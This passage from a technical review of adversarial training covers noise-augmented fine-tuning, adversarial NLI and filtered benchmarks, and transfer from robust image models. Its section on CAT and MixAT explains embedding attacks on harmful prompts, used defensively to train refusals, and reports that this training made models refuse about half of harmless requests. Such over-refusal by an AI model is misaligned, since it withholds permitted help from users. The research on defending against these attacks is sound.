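Asking for longer answers closed half the gap, even though the answers were still much shorter than those of the noise-trained model. Preventing the model from stopping matched the length, but a model forced to continue after it has finished will probably ramble. Neither control rules out length as the main cause. In a small human comparison, the noise-trained model won 88 of 140 cases and drew 22. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and they too saw answers of different lengths.

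Later work gives more reason to doubt these gains. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected the benchmark for length, which raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that refining the training answers and adding noise together raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval from 3.2% to 7.9%, at almost constant length. But with other base models, noise added at most 0.32 points, and it did not consistently help on MT-Bench, another test of conversation. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that noise beat ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, but that training only a small set of added weights, which left the model relying mainly on its pretrained knowledge, did better still.

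Jain and colleagues' analysis suggests that the noise reduced overfitting. The noise-trained model fitted the Alpaca answers less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. The noise seems to have changed how much the model copies the style of its training answers, including their brevity. The flat knowledge scores suggest that the noise did not add to the model's knowledge. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) also cites these scores as a limit of the method.

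### Whether the worst case is needed

Jain and colleagues compared random noise with FreeLB. On AlpacaEval, with ChatGPT as judge, LLaMA-1-7B scored 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with a tuned version of FreeLB and 67.5% with random noise. FreeLB's attack was therefore unnecessary for this gain, and possibly a hindrance. The comparison is weaker evidence about the earlier results, because a benchmark that rewards long answers is very different from one that tests finding a fact in a passage. The main FreeLB, SMART and ALUM experiments used ordinary training, other attacks or longer training as controls, so they don't show what random noise would have done.

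*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating logic from subject matter, scored 57.53 with FreeLB and the same with a less compute-intensive penalty for inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because the attack multiplied the training time.

Researchers still use random noise when fine-tuning on small datasets. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to 1,693 sentences of financial text, and *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise during training to reduce false statements.

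### Adversarial training against harmful prompts

In large generative models, embedding attacks have mostly returned to their original purpose, defence. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method called CAT. The attacker takes a harmful request $x$ and looks for the change $\delta^*$ to its embeddings that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Training then minimizes the average of

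$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

The first two terms make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations $(x', y')$, because without it a model may learn to refuse everything. Searching for attacks in real text had taken hundreds of times more computation than computing embedding attacks, and training on embedding attacks still protected models against many text attacks.

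ALUM trains a model to keep its predictions stable when ordinary text is slightly perturbed. By contrast, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) explains that training against harmful prompts treats prompts mainly as triggers for bad answers rather than as inputs whose meaning the model must preserve. This difference matters for accuracy, because there is little reason to expect such training to improve general ability.

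*MixAT* (2025) measured CAT's effects on models with up to 32 billion weights. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MT-Bench contains conversations scored by an AI judge. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in a test for excessive refusals.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
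|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2 → 54.5 | 55.2 → 50.5 | 61.4 → 53.7 | 98.8% → 50.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.8 → 58.0 | 49.1 → 50.9 | 73.3 → 65.7 | 98.0% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 → 76.5 | 57.8 → 59.7 | 85.3 → 71.8 | 99.2% → 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 → 79.7 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 85.4 → 72.4 | 98.8% → 42.0% |

Knowledge scores fell by one to three points, conversation scores fell by much more, and the models refused about half of the harmless requests. The small rises on ARC-Challenge probably did not come from the attack, since training the same three models on reworded harmful prompts, with no change to the embeddings, raised their scores by similar amounts. This training also lowered the larger Qwen model's MT-Bench score to 71.6, so the fine-tuning itself seems to cause most of that drop. The excessive refusals seem to come from the embedding attack, since the same model answered 92%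 of harmless requests after training on reworded prompts alone.

Multiple-choice scores can hide this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers usually run MMLU and ARC without the chat format used for real users' messages. One model trained against text attacks still scored reasonably well on such tests but refused the request "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful prompts in its training were also phrased as commands.

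Milder training does less harm. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the strength of a related method on a two-billion-parameter model, and a few settings gave slightly higher MMLU scores than the original model but made it less robust. In *MixAT*, applying only part of the learned weight change slightly improved some scores. Stronger defences have not removed the trade-off. The method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) lowers attack success rates further, but reduces usefulness about as much as CAT and MixAT do.

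### Gains in larger models

The best evidence that perturbing word embeddings improves general ability comes from models that are tiny by current standards. The BERT model in ALUM's controlled comparison has 110 million weights, and the large RoBERTa has 356 million. ALUM raised MNLI accuracy by 0.5 points for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.7 for the larger one, so the benefit did not clearly shrink with size in this range. DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, also used adversarial fine-tuning.

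No published study seems to have repeated ALUM's time-matched comparison on a generative model with billions of weights. NEFTune was tested on a model with 70 billion weights, but only with a single dataset, and its gains there were in how often a judge preferred the model's answers, with no control for length. The accuracy gains reported in 2019 and 2020 have therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted in large models. A fair test would pretrain two such models with equal computation and fresh text, one with adversarial perturbations and the other with random noise, and compare both with ordinary pretraining.

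## Experiments with adversarially collected and filtered text

Researchers can also look for a language model's weaknesses with real sentences instead of altered embeddings. In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a current model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, researchers use models to find and discard a dataset's easy examples, which can often be answered through shortcuts. Both methods produce harder tests, and researchers have also trained models on the resulting data. Training on these hard examples worked better than training on the same number of ordinary ones in some experiments and worse in others.

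### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), the task behind RTE and MNLI, a model decides whether a passage makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, definitely true, definitely false or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write hypotheses that fooled a model. Each round went as follows:

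1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, such as "definitely false", and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. The model predicts a label, and the worker sees the probabilities.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why, and two other people check the label. A third settles disagreements.
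5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round against it.

One passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat, and the model labeled this as true.

| Round | Model attacked | New training examples | Examples that verifiably fooled the model |
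|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on more data including round 1 | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on rounds 1 and 2 as well | 100,459 | 8.6% |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia alone, the share of successful examples fell to 6.9%. The test sets contain only verified examples that fooled the model, but the training sets also include the failed attempts.

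The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on ordinary data alone and after adding all three rounds. The last three rows are stress tests that each target one weakness.

| Test | Ordinary data | With adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 22.4% | 44.4% |
| SNLI | 92.7% | 92.6% |
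| MNLI, same kinds of text | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Nie and colleagues reported record scores on SNLI and MNLI, but their model achieved most of the improvement over earlier records without the adversarial data. The published RoBERTa score on MNLI was 90.2%, and their own RoBERTa reached 90.8% when trained only on SNLI and MNLI. The large gains were on the adversarial tests and on specific skills. Numerical reasoning improved most, and the workers who wrote the adversarial examples had often used it, in 38% of the first-round examples analysed and 32% of the second-round ones.

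They also compared training sets of equal size by replacing some ordinary examples with adversarial ones. In the smaller comparison, SNLI accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while MNLI accuracy rose by 0.5 points on familiar kinds of text and fell by 0.1 points on unfamiliar kinds. In the larger comparison, none of these scores changed by more than 0.1 points. The researchers concluded that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data, which is true for the adversarial tests but hardly for SNLI and MNLI.

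### SWAG and HellaSwag

Crowdworkers tend to leave clues in the wrong answers they write, for example by using "not" more often in false statements. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used a language model to write the wrong answers instead, and introduced adversarial filtering to remove the clues the model left. The dataset has 113,000 questions based on video captions. Each question gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations, one of which is right.

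For every scene, the language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings. The filter started with nine of them and repeated these steps:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones by style, using such clues as length and word choice.
3. In the second part, find generated endings that the classifiers easily recognize as fake.
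4. Replace up to two of these per question with generated endings that the classifiers find more convincing.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People then checked the endings and removed any that were too plausible. Humans answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

BERT reached 86.7% within months, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings without the scenes, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, although guessing would give 25%. BERT had evidently learned to recognize the text generator's style, which the older classifiers in the filter could not detect.

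The researchers therefore used BERT as the filter and GPT, a stronger language model, as the generator. With the old generator, filtering could not reduce BERT's accuracy much below 75%, but with GPT the accuracy fell below 30%. They also added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow, in which people easily notice nonsense that models miss. On the resulting 70,000 questions, humans scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

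A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, a harder version of the same task. SWAG had been filtered against weak classifiers, which left patterns that a stronger model could learn instead of the task.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's filter needs a supply of replacement answers. AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced, only deletes examples, so it works on almost any labelled dataset:

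1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple linear classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random subset.
3. Have every classifier predict the answers to the examples it did not train on.
4. Give each example $i$ a predictability score,
$$\tilde{p}(i)=\frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}.$$
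5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, then start again from step 2 with the rest.

AFLite stops when few examples score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size. WinoGrande used 64 classifiers, a threshold of 0.75, and at most 500 deletions per pass. If 50 classifiers predict the answer to an example and 45 are right, its score is 0.9 and AFLite may delete it. The method assumes that a linear classifier can't reason about the example, so consistently correct predictions suggest that the classifiers are using a shortcut.

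WinoGrande consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Crowdworkers wrote the problems. In one problem that AFLite flagged, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because it finds "them" exciting. A model can choose the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" with the positive phrase about them, without understanding the situation.

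AFLite kept 12,282 problems and removed about 31,000 as too easy. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 9,248 filtered training problems, it did no better than chance on the filtered test set. When they trained it on 10,234 problems from the full training set, which includes the removed ones, it scored 74.7%. Training on all 40,938 raised its score to 79.1%. Humans scored 94.0%. RoBERTa therefore had to be trained on some of the easy problems to learn to solve the hard ones.

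Training on WinoGrande also helped on other tests. RoBERTa's accuracy on the original set of 273 such problems, written by experts, was 90.1% after training on WinoGrande and 83.1% after training on an older collection of 1,886 problems. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, first training on WinoGrande raised accuracy from 86.4% to 90.6%. But these models also trained on the problems that filtering had removed, so the gains are evidence for using a large human-written dataset, not for filtering it. The researchers warned that the other tests might contain similar shortcuts.

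*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested AFLite more thoroughly. It reduced SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000 and compared this subset with a random one of the same size. Most of the table concerns HANS, which contains hypotheses that reuse words from the first sentence but do not follow from it. For example, "The judge next to the lawyer laughed" does not imply "The lawyer laughed".

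| Test of RoBERTa | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, shared sequence of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests of competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |

Filtering helped a great deal on HANS, which was designed to expose the kind of shortcut that AFLite removes. On the study's seven other categories, models trained on the filtered data scored within three points of models trained on the full dataset, with each group ahead on some. Matching the full dataset with a third of the examples reduces the computation needed for training, though running the filter adds some back.

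A stricter filter left 92,000 training examples. When the researchers filtered the test data as well, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on 92,000 random examples lowered accuracy only to 88.3%, so the smaller training set was not the main cause. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite deletes some examples that are easy for good reasons and keeps some that are ambiguous or mislabelled.

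The method was less successful on images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A when trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% when trained on a random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that filtering worked better on text because RoBERTa had already learned general features from a large collection of text, while the image networks had to learn everything from the filtered data.

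### Random assignment of question writers

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in their writers, passages and pay, any of which could affect their value for training. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences with a randomized experiment. They used Dynabench, a research platform where people try to fool live models. The 741 question writers saw short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions on each, with answers taken from the passage. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to try to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Everyone received 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

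The researchers assembled three sets of questions from the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT, the second a random sample of all the questions written to fool it, and the third a random sample of ordinary questions. Each set had the same number of questions per passage and about 11,300 training questions in total.

The table gives RoBERTa's results with each set added to 23,100 existing questions. The scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly, averaged over three adversarial test sets and over 12 datasets from other sources.

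| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Plus questions written to fool BERT, successful or not | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Plus ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Training on adversarial questions helped much more than training on ordinary ones on adversarial tests, but less on other datasets. The questions that had fooled BERT lowered the average on other datasets by more than four points. BERT showed the same pattern. When it trained only on the new questions, ordinary ones gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

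The main exception was DROP, another adversarially built dataset, which requires numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on questions written to fool BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with seven of the ordinary ones. Workers had found this weakness in BERT and kept using it, so their questions gave a model more practice with numbers and less with dates and people.

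### Twenty rounds on the same paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the rounds continue and the model keeps improving. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs and a simpler, two-label form of NLI. Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, or with a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 per round.

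The test set had nearly 1,000 examples about the same ten paragraphs. NLI researchers wrote the examples without a model, so the test's design did not favour adversarial data.

Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated loop had an accuracy of 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. Training on data written against the fixed model gave a result in between. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

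The advantage also appeared in ALBERT, a stronger model that had played no part in the collection. ALBERT reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed loop and 85.8% with data from the updated loop. But the gap between ordinary and updated data was about half as large as for RoBERTa, so some of the data's value was specific to RoBERTa.

Adversarial examples took longer to write and check and cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged a small number of them better value than many ordinary ones. However, the gains did not carry over to HANS or to the part of MNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text, where all three final models did about as well as the initial model, which had trained on none of the new data.

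### Synthetic adversarial questions

People are slow and expensive, so Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a model to imitate them. They started from AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people had written to fool three different models. The training part has 30,000 questions about passages from SQuAD. Their pipeline had four steps:

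1. Choose a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use one model to pick out phrases that could be answers.
3. Use a second model, trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, to write a question for each phrase.
4. Have six question-answering models try the question. Keep it if at least five give the intended answer. Otherwise, relabel it if at least two agree with each other, and discard it if none do.

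RoBERTa trained first on about 315,000 of these synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones. It achieved an F1 score of 58.0 on the hardest part of AdversarialQA, compared with 53.1 for a model trained only on the human-written questions. The synthetic questions also improved results on nine of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. In a new randomized test on Dynabench, people fooled the model 8.8% of the time, down from 17.6%. Adding 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages slightly raised the average score on the 12 datasets, but people fooled that model 12.3% of the time.

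It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the adversarial questions. None of the final models trained on synthetic questions from a generator that had seen only ordinary ones, so a large amount of ordinary synthetic data might have had a similar effect. A smaller comparison gives some indication. Bartolo and colleagues trained several generators, had each write 87,598 questions, and used these alone to train RoBERTa:

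| Questions the generator learned from | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on hardest part of AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| 30,000 adversarial | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| Both | 84.7 | 28.8 |

Adversarial examples alone made the generator worse for ordinary questions, and combining the two sets of examples worked better than using either alone. But the combined set was the largest, so its two-point advantage on SQuAD may be due only to its size.

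### Why the studies disagree

Adversarial data did worse than ordinary data on most ordinary tests in the randomized study, but better in the 20-round study. The number of rounds explains part of the difference, since ordinary data also did better in the first four rounds of the longer study. When the model never changes, workers can earn bonuses by repeating one trick, as they did with numerical questions. Retraining the model makes old tricks stop working and pushes workers towards new ones.

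Measurements of diversity support this explanation. In equal-sized samples from the 20-round study, data from the updated loop contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 24,800 for the fixed loop and 23,300 for ordinary writing. Sentences from the updated loop were also longer and more complex. A model that saw the hypothesis without the paragraph could guess the label 75.4% of the time in ordinary data but 69.7% of the time in data from the updated loop, which means that the updated loop's hypotheses contained fewer clues to the label.

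The amount of writing per passage probably also matters. Workers in the 20-round study produced about 700 usable examples for each paragraph, whereas the randomized study used at most five questions per passage. People who must write hundreds of sentences about the same paragraph soon run out of obvious ones, so a model that rejects the obvious ones becomes more useful. Ordinary writing would not become repetitive as quickly if people had millions of different passages to draw on.

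The two studies also used different tests. Wallace and colleagues found a gain on new questions about familiar paragraphs but none on unfamiliar text, where Kaushik and colleagues found losses. Adversarial data seems to help repair particular weaknesses and cover a narrow subject thoroughly, but neither study shows that it improves a model's general ability more than the same amount of ordinary data.

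### Harder benchmarks as a second route to capability

Adversarial data can also affect capabilities when no model is trained on it. Once most models score near the human level on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell which new method is better. A harder benchmark makes the differences measurable again and gives researchers a target. HellaSwag and WinoGrande became standard tests for language models, so adversarial datasets may have influenced capabilities more as benchmarks than as training data. Their influence as benchmarks is also much harder to measure, because researchers without them would have used other benchmarks.

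In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. They argue that researchers should instead work on better test design, more reliable labels and larger test sets.

Adversarial tests can also be unfair to the model used to build them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test data with AFLite using 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. In smaller experiments with Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, scores fell for models in general, but disproportionately for the model that the test writers had tried to fool.

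Writing test examples to fool one model can distort its comparison with another, as the original Adversarial NLI results show. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by five points on MNLI. It led by 16.4 points on the first-round test, which workers wrote to fool BERT, but by less than one point on the second and third, which they wrote to fool RoBERTa. A researcher who looked only at the later rounds would conclude that the two models were almost equally good.

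The bias does not always reverse a ranking. HellaSwag was filtered using BERT, and BERT still had the highest score of the models tested. Using several different models to build a test should reduce the bias, but the test will still reflect the weaknesses those models share.

### Problems written by models and chosen by difficulty

Bartolo and colleagues trained their question generator on questions that people had written to fool models, so it comes directly from adversarial data collection. Some methods for training current reasoning models look similar but have other origins. These models learn by reinforcement learning, which has them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforces the successful attempts.

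Developers often choose these problems by difficulty. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the score is

$$p(1-p).$$

Variation in a model's results on a problem is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. If eight attempts all succeed or all fail, none differs from the average and the model has nothing to learn from, so developers prefer problems that it solves only sometimes.

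Self-play task generation produces problems automatically. One copy of a model writes them, another tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The copy that writes the problems receives the highest reward when the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

Both methods resemble adversarial data work, but their origins and goals differ. Active learning has aimed to choose informative examples since the 1990s or earlier, and game-playing programs were improving through self-play long before crowdworkers began writing questions to fool BERT. A crowdworker earns a bonus whenever the model fails, even if the question is too hard to learn from, whereas the two methods here avoid problems that the model never solves. Keeping only the hardest examples can fail, as it did in WinoGrande, where RoBERTa learned nothing useful from them.

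To show that difficulty caused a gain, a study would need a control like the one Kaushik and colleagues used, with an equal number of problems from the same source chosen without regard to difficulty. It would also need a baseline that uses the same amount of compute, because writing problems and attempting each one many times takes a lot of computation. A problem that a model keeps getting wrong may be hard, but the answer supplied with it may also be wrong. When Bartolo and colleagues checked 30 questions from each generator, seven from the one trained only on adversarial questions were faulty, compared with three from the one trained on ordinary questions.

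## Transfer studies of adversarially trained models on new tasks and shifted data

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on the task it was trained for. Two studies from 2020 found that such a classifier can be a better starting point for other tasks than one trained normally. The gains were large when the new images were small and blurry or when few of them had labels, and much smaller otherwise. Newer work on encoders pretrained with hundreds of millions of captioned images has not established a similar advantage.

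### Fixed features and full fine-tuning

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. Someone with 8,000 photographs of cars has too few to train a large network from scratch, but can start from one already trained on ImageNet.

In fixed-feature transfer, the pretrained weights $\theta$ stay frozen. Each new image $x$ passes through the network, which turns it into a list of numbers $h_\theta(x)$, and the developer trains only a new final layer $W$ on these features:

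$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W h_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

Full-network transfer minimizes the same loss over both $W$ and $\theta$, so every weight can change. It takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy. Fixed-feature transfer more directly tests what the network learned in pretraining. Neither method needs adversarial examples during training on the new task.

### Results on 12 image datasets

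In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues compared normal and adversarial pretraining. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both normally and against PGD attacks with nine budgets from 0.01 to 5. Each budget is the maximum Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 3 would change each colour value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels, and a budget of 0.01 by less than a hundredth of a level.

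ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% with ordinary training to 74.1% with adversarial training at a budget of 0.25 and 62.8% at a budget of 3. The researchers transferred every network to 12 datasets, each with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. The table lists the highest accuracy for each kind of pretraining, ordinary first and adversarial second.

| Dataset | Fixed features | Full fine-tuning |
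|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.6% → 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.1% | 86.0% → 89.0% |
| Aircraft | 38.7% → 44.1% | 86.6% → 86.2% |
| Cars | 44.6% → 50.7% | 91.5% → 91.5% |
| Food | 65.8% → 69.3% | 88.6% → 89.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 55.9% → 58.8% | 63.7% → 64.9% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.1% → 92.8% | 94.8% → 95.6% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.8% → 85.1% | 86.6% → 87.6% |
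| Birds | 48.4% → 50.7% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
| Textures | 70.1% → 70.4% | 75.8% → 76.9% |
| Pets | 91.8% → 92.1% | 94.2% → 94.5% |
| Flowers | 91.9% → 91.8% | 97.0% → 97.2% |

The average gain was 5.1 points with fixed features and 0.8 points after full fine-tuning. These figures somewhat favour adversarial training, because they compare its best result across four networks and nine budgets with the best result of ordinary training across four networks.

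The widest network produced all 12 of the best adversarial results with fixed features, and much of its advantage appeared at the smallest attack budget, 0.01. Training at that budget raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 72.9% and on food from 65.0% to 69.3%, while the other three networks changed by about two points or less on either dataset. Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks keep improving with width when ordinary ones stop. But training against such a weak attack should have little effect, so some other difference between the training runs may explain the gains.

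The ResNet-50 results support a more cautious estimate. With fixed features and the best budget for each dataset, the model gained 15 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on aircraft, and between two and three on cars, textures and Caltech-101. On the other six datasets, the gain was less than one point. After full fine-tuning, the model gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and about one on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, with little or no gain on most of the others.

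The study has no compute-matched baseline. Adversarial pretraining with three attack steps takes about four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining of a ResNet-50, and ordinary pretraining of a ResNet-50 with twice the width takes roughly three times as much. After full fine-tuning, the wider network beat the adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 on nine of the 12 datasets. With fixed features, the adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 did better on eight, and it takes less computation to run than the wider network.

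### Object detection and segmentation

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection models. The best adversarially trained network raised average precision from 52.8 to 53.9 on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark. On COCO, it raised the detection score from 39.80 to 40.07 and the score for outlining each object from 36.92 to 37.08.

The COCO gains are only two or three times the typical variation between runs, and they come from comparing the best of three adversarially trained networks with a single ordinary one. Another ordinary ResNet-50, for which the detection software's settings had been tuned, scored 0.07 points higher on COCO detection than the best adversarially trained network.

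### Separating robustness from ImageNet accuracy

Earlier experiments had found that ordinary networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. Adversarially trained networks can be exceptions. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3 was 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinarily trained one, but 15 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 when the features were kept fixed.

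Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness and reduces accuracy. To isolate the effect of accuracy, they held the perturbation budget at 3 and varied the architecture. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66% across six architectures and accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after full fine-tuning, compared with 79% for the same architectures with ordinary training. Among equally robust networks, the more accurate ones transferred better. ImageNet accuracy accounted for less of the variation on some other datasets, including only 38% on flowers.

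It is harder to show that robustness improves transfer when ImageNet accuracy is equal. An adversarially trained DenseNet-161 and an ordinarily trained MobileNet-v2 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (66.1% and 65.3%), and on CIFAR-10 DenseNet-161 reached 98.7% and MobileNet-v2 95.9%. But DenseNet-161 is a much larger network, which could explain the difference. When the researchers trained DenseNet-161 both ways, the ordinary version transferred better to all five of the datasets tested other than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

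### Why the best budget depends on the dataset

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For most other datasets, it was at least ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the details that distinguish the classes are. If two classes differ in a single pixel by an amount smaller than the budget, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the difference it needs to tell them apart.

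The researchers enlarged small images to fit the network, which made differences between classes more likely to exceed the perturbation budget. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 256 pixels across turns each pixel into a block of about 64, so the Euclidean distance between two images becomes about eight times as large.

To test the effect of resolution, the researchers shrank every dataset to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged it again. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 3 lowered ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on sharp bird photographs from 48.4% to 37.1%, but raised it on the blurred versions from 13.9% to 23.0%. For aircraft, the gain from adversarial training grew from 2 points to nearly 13 when the images were blurred. The researchers do not regard this as conclusive, but it suggests that low resolution explains much of the large gain on CIFAR. An ordinary network relies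 on fine detail that the enlarged images lack.

### Transfer with few labels

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training (76.1% accuracy on ImageNet) with one trained adversarially at a perturbation budget of 3 (57.9%). They fine-tuned only the last few layers of each, using different numbers of labelled images from the new task. The table shows accuracy after each kind of pretraining.

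| Labelled images | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% → 37.9% | 48.5% → 51.9% | 8.0% → 8.5% |
| 800 | 49.2% → 71.2% | 74.2% → 78.7% | 27.6% → 33.7% |
| 3,200 | 74.3% → 85.6% | 83.8% → 87.6% | 51.5% → 56.9% |
| Full training set | 95.3% → 96.0% | 95.4% → 95.9% | 78.5% → 79.2% |

On house numbers, the adversarially pretrained network did better with 800 labeled images than the ordinary pretrained network did with 1,600. It also learned faster. With 3,200 images, it was ahead of the ordinary network on all six of the study's datasets after 11 epochs. With the full house-number training set, its advantage shrank to less than one point, and a network trained from scratch scored 96.5%, higher than both pretrained networks.

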